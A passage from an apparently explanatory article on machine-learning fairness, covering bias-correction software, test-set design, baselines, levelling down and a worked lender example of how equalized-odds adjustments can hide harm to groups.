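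Bias can also remain in the part of the system that processes the prompt. Image generators usually represent words with a separate model, which developers often leave unchanged while training the rest. If that model associates "doctor" mainly with men, the word suggests a man before image generation begins. Adding pictures of female doctors doesn't change that association, although the rest of the system may learn to compensate. Smith and colleagues report that retraining from scratch is often too expensive, and that filtering the images may make a model less versatile. Researchers have therefore recently favoured briefly training the finished model further.

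A dataset with equal numbers from each group can still have biased labels, which counting the examples won't reveal. In the chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used, 54% were from men and 46% from women, yet changing a fifth of the women's positive labels was enough to create a gap in detection between the sexes.

### Software for correcting data

Three open-source packages contain most of the corrections for tables:

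| Package | Corrections to data | Other functions | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360, from IBM | Reweighing, learned fair representations, disparate impact remover, optimised pre-processing | Fairness measures for data and models, corrections during and after training, a version for the language R | Version 0.6.1, from April 2024, was still the latest in May 2026 |
| Fairlearn | Removal of correlations with the protected attribute, learned fair representations | Fairness measures, training with fairness constraints, separate cut-offs for each group | Version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026 |
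| Aequitas | Massaging and other relabelling, resampling, feature editing, removal of features closely correlated with the protected attribute | Audits with charts, training with fairness constraints, separate cut-offs for each group | Version 1.0.0 was available in May 2026 |

AIF360 has the best-known data corrections, but its development has almost stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page shows only two code changes in a year and lists support for Python versions up to 3.11, so users with newer versions may need a separate environment. Fairlearn is more actively maintained. Its developers added learned fair representations in *v0.13.0* and fixed a fault in them in *v0.14.0*, so the newer release is the better choice for that method.

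Aequitas is designed for yes-or-no decisions, according to its PyPI page, while the other two also handle predicted quantities. According to a comparison in *Aequitas Flow* (2024), of the three, only Aequitas could search automatically for each method's best settings.

A developer can reweigh a dataset without any of these packages by calculating the weights from four counts, as in the loan example, and passing them to ordinary training software. Ionescu and colleagues did this for all six of their classifiers with scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library.

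## Checking whether a correction worked

A developer who has corrected the data, the training or the model's outputs still has to find out whether anyone is better off. The usual evidence is a smaller gap between groups. But a gap can shrink by chance, because the test data are unrepresentative, or because one group's results got worse. A sound check has five steps:

1. Before correcting anything, set aside a test set with the same mix of groups and outcomes as the population the model will serve.
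2. Compare the corrected model with an uncorrected one, tuned just as carefully, and with simple baselines.
3. Repeat the comparison with several seeds.
4. Report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.
5. Look for levelling down, where the better-off group loses and nobody else gains.

### A test set with realistic proportions

Some testers balance the test set to contain equal numbers of each combination of group and label. This can make a gap disappear without any correction. Suppose a model reproduces every label in the loan records, and so has the same statistical parity difference of 20 points. If the tester draws 50 approved and 50 refused applicants from each group, the same model approves half of each group, and the difference is zero.

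Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured this effect on language models that classify people from a written description. They tested eight methods of reducing bias by including 16 labelled examples in the prompt. Most of the methods chose the examples for their mix of groups and labels. The average gap was 36% to 138% larger, depending on the measure, on 512 random cases from the Adult census records than on 512 balanced ones.

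The 138% figure, which is for the statistical parity difference, is the most reliable. Balancing changes how many people of each kind are in the test, but not how the model treats each kind, so on average it shouldn't affect the gap in true-positive rates. That gap still appeared to be 50% larger on the random cases, probably because so few people in the smaller groups had high incomes. The gap by race averaged 0.08 on the balanced cases and 0.16 on the random ones, but only 0.07 in the main experiments, which had a much larger test set with natural proportions.

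In those main experiments, eight established corrections for ordinary models produced average gaps 48% to 60% smaller than the prompts did, and accuracy 11% higher. The prompts used GPT-4o-mini, an older model. GPT-5 and three other newer models also did worse than the established methods, but the researchers tested them only on Adult. The prompts were at a disadvantage because they contained 16 examples, while the other methods learned from all the training data. Fine-tuning language models on the full data made them perform about as well as the established methods.

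If a developer corrects a dataset by resampling it, the test set must stay unchanged. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) split 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, using half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. They added synthetic records only to the training data, so the 42,138 test records kept their natural proportions.

### The uncorrected model as a baseline

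A model that approves everyone has no gap between groups, so a gap of zero means little by itself. Testers can include this model as a baseline to show how a useless solution scores, but it is more informative to compare the corrected model with the same model without the correction.

That baseline needs proper tuning too. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared a range of corrections with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. Most of the corrections did not do significantly better than the ordinary model once the researchers took accuracy into account. Ordinary training choices, such as the size of each adjustment to the model, also changed the gaps. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, improved fairness more consistently without reducing accuracy.

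Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison on tabular data in *Bias Begins with Data*. Their FairGround collection contains 44 datasets, which they combined with different protected attributes to make 136 scenarios. In each scenario they trained one uncorrected model and seven corrected ones, each with five random seeds, making 5,440 models in total. Many corrections changed the scores by 0.01 or less. When a correction narrowed a gap, accuracy often fell.

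No method was best in every scenario. Learned fair representations were among the methods that tended to rank well, but the order varied considerably. This method also failed outright in some cases. In tests by Oldfield and colleagues, for instance, it gave everyone in German Credit the same label. *FairSelect* (2026) found that only a minority of single corrections improved fairness, though combinations did so more often.

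Simson and colleagues then looked for dataset characteristics that predict how well each method works. How well the other features predicted the protected attribute mattered for all seven methods, which fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that biased labels do more damage when proxies are strong. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods and negligible for others. A developer therefore can't choose a correction based on how it ranked on someone else's data.

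This is a particular problem because so much of the evidence comes from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Simson and colleagues list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among these datasets' known flaws. Models trained on Adult predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which people rarely have to decide. The COMPAS labels may contain the police bias described earlier. A corrected version of German Credit, called South German Credit, has been available since 2019, but researchers still use the original.

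### How much changes in an ordinary rerun

If an auditor hides some people's group membership, repeats the comparison and gets a different recommendation, the missing labels may not be the reason. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025, revised July 2026), Tomar measured how often a recommendation changes anyway. The audits covered four prediction tasks based on American census surveys and used a fixed rule to choose among five options, including reweighing and no correction.

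Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Reporting only the 37.3% would therefore make missing labels appear to cause instability that the audit already had.

The two figures aren't fully comparable, because each rerun also drew a new sample of records, while the hidden-label comparisons used the same records. They support the conclusion that hiding labels mattered less than repeating the whole audit, but they don't show that hiding labels had no effect. Many of the changes came from cases where the winner led by only a small margin. When Tomar counted only cases where each audit's winner led by at least 1 percentage point, hiding labels changed the recommendation in 18.1% of them.

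Only the setting with no group labels exceeded the rerun figure, with the recommendation changing 60.2% of the time. Without labels, reweighing and one other correction do nothing, so three of the five options were the same model under different names. Counting those three as one option reduced the figure to 43.7%. An audit report should therefore state which options were identical and how often reruns picked the recommended option.

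### Adjusting a model's outputs

A developer who can't retrain a model, perhaps because a vendor controls it, can still adjust its outputs. The usual method is to give each group its own cut-off score. To satisfy equalized odds, the cut-offs must make both the false positive rate and the false negative rate the same across groups.

This requirement tends to cause levelling down, because rates can be equal only at a level the model can reach for the group it predicts worst. Suppose the lender sets cut-offs that, in each group, approve 20% of the applicants who can't repay. The model then approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A but only 60% in group B, because its scores are less accurate for group B. No cut-off can raise group B's rate to 80% without approving more people who can't repay, but the software can lower group A's rate to 60% by making some decisions at random.

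In Tomar's audits, this adjustment narrowed the equalized odds difference across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination. Part of this loss arose because the method chose its cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, while the others maximised plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 for the worst-off combination. The hardest-hit combination typically lost 7.6 points more plain accuracy than the population as a whole, compared with 5.6 points in ordinary reruns. For balanced accuracy, the extra loss was 5.6 points, compared with 6.2 in reruns. Tomar treats balanced accuracy as the fairer test and concludes that the loss was general.

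An auditor following Tomar's rule, which allows a correction to lower accuracy by at most 1 point, would reject most of these results anyway. Only 1.7% of the cases in which the adjustment narrowed a gap for race or sex met the rule. In 61.7% of those that did, results for combinations of race and sex got worse, compared with 55.0% in reruns of the uncorrected model, a difference within the margin of error. The 13.3-point figure was measured without a limit on accuracy loss, so it is a poor estimate of what a careful auditor would recommend.

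Adjustment works best when the gap is large. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's adjustment to data on defendants, students, patients, borrowers and others. It narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and model with an initial statistical parity difference above 20 points, but widened it in three of the four with a difference below 5 points.

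All five failures with large gaps came from errors in the test design:

- **Tiny groups:** The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The measure compares the most and least favoured groups, so one person could determine the result. For one model, the gap appeared to grow from 57 points to 71. Among groups of at least 30 people, it shrank from 20 to 16. Small groups explained four of the failures.
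- **Cut-offs chosen on training data:** One model had memorised its training records, so its scores there were a poor guide to new cases. For predictions of student performance, its gap rose from 24 points to 36. With cut-offs chosen on separate data, it fell to less than 1.

The evidence of harm is weaker, because the three small gaps grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and two of them were between types of business rather than groups of people. Measuring the gap before adjusting anything is still sensible.

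Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, report more favourable results for output adjustment. They trained models on synthetic records with differential privacy, then tested them on real held-out data over 20 seeds. Compared with uncorrected models trained on the same kind of synthetic records, the corrections narrowed the gap between groups in true-positive rates by 12 points on average and the statistical parity difference by 9, but widened the accuracy gap by 2 points.

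On a score that combined accuracy with either of the first two gaps, output adjustment beat corrections to the data in 73% of comparisons and corrections during training in 79%. Each comparison used the best-scoring method of each type, so a developer who picked one method in advance might do worse. These averages also don't show whether any group's results improved, so they don't rule out the levelling down that Tomar found.

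### What the gap leaves out

The college study shows why the tester should report each group's error rates. McConvey and colleagues tried six ways of adjusting the output of a model that predicts which students will succeed, so that advisers can contact the rest. One adjustment brought the predicted success rate close to 50% for both men and women. But the model then correctly identified only 59% of the women who succeeded, down from 97%, and 64% of the men who succeeded, down from 93%. It also flagged about half of all students, although advisers could contact only 8% to 25%.

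Two other adjustments widened the gap they were meant to narrow, because the researchers' software treated the smaller group, international students, as the disadvantaged one. Before the adjustments, the model already predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. A higher predicted success rate doesn't necessarily help students. Under one of the two adjustments, the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%, so fewer of them would have heard from an adviser.

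Levelling down can also affect a lender's customers. In Narla's data on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After adjustment the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the adjusted model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Some of this increase comes from the switch to balanced accuracy. To separate that effect from the effect of the correction, the tester would need another baseline, the uncorrected model with a single cut-off for everyone, chosen to maximise balanced accuracy.

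Other measures have the same weakness. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), a correction equalized calibration across comments about different groups only by making the scores badly calibrated for all comments. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta could meet the terms of a legal settlement on advertising by showing fewer people ads for opportunities. Meta's system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw the ads.

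A developer can rule out some of this by adding a condition. In a simulated ad platform in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), levelling down stopped when the platform had to show the same total number of ads as before. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two aims for a model that accepts or rejects people. Minimising the gap can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group, while putting the worst-off group first lowers no group's acceptance rate. Tan and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call fairness without harm:

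$$R_g(h)\le R_g(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } g$$

Here $R_g$ is the average error for group $g$, $h$ is the corrected model, and $h_0$ is the uncorrected one. The correction fails the test if even one group does worse.

### Reading a before-and-after table

Suppose the hypothetical lender adjusts its cut-offs for equalized odds and tests the result on 1,000 new applicants. Suppose also that it knows which of them could repay.

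| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved, group A | 320 of 400 (80%) | 232 of 400 (58%) |
| Creditworthy applicants approved, group B | 36 of 60 (60%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Other applicants approved, group A | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Other applicants approved, group B | 28 of 140 (20%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| Equalized odds difference | 20 points | 3 points |
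| Statistical parity difference | 18 points | 8.5 points |
| Accuracy | 78.8% | 69.7% |

The first two rows show that the lender now refuses 88 more creditworthy people in group A and three more in group B. The lender is also worse off, because it makes 91 fewer good loans and just as many bad ones. A reader who saw only the two differences would conclude that the correction had worked.

A difference of three people out of 60 could be chance, so the lender should rerun the test with other seeds before concluding that the adjustment harmed group B. But the table shows no sign that it helped. The correction fails Tan and colleagues' test because group A's error rate rose from 20% to 31%.

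The lender could instead keep group A's cut-off and lower group B's. If that approved 80% of group B's creditworthy applicants and 40% of its other applicants, 12 more creditworthy people and 28 more people who can't repay would get loans. The equalized odds difference would still be 20 points, because a gap in wrongful approvals would replace the gap in correct ones. To help group B without the extra bad loans, the lender needs a model that predicts repayment more accurately for that group, and changing the cut-off can't improve the model's accuracy.
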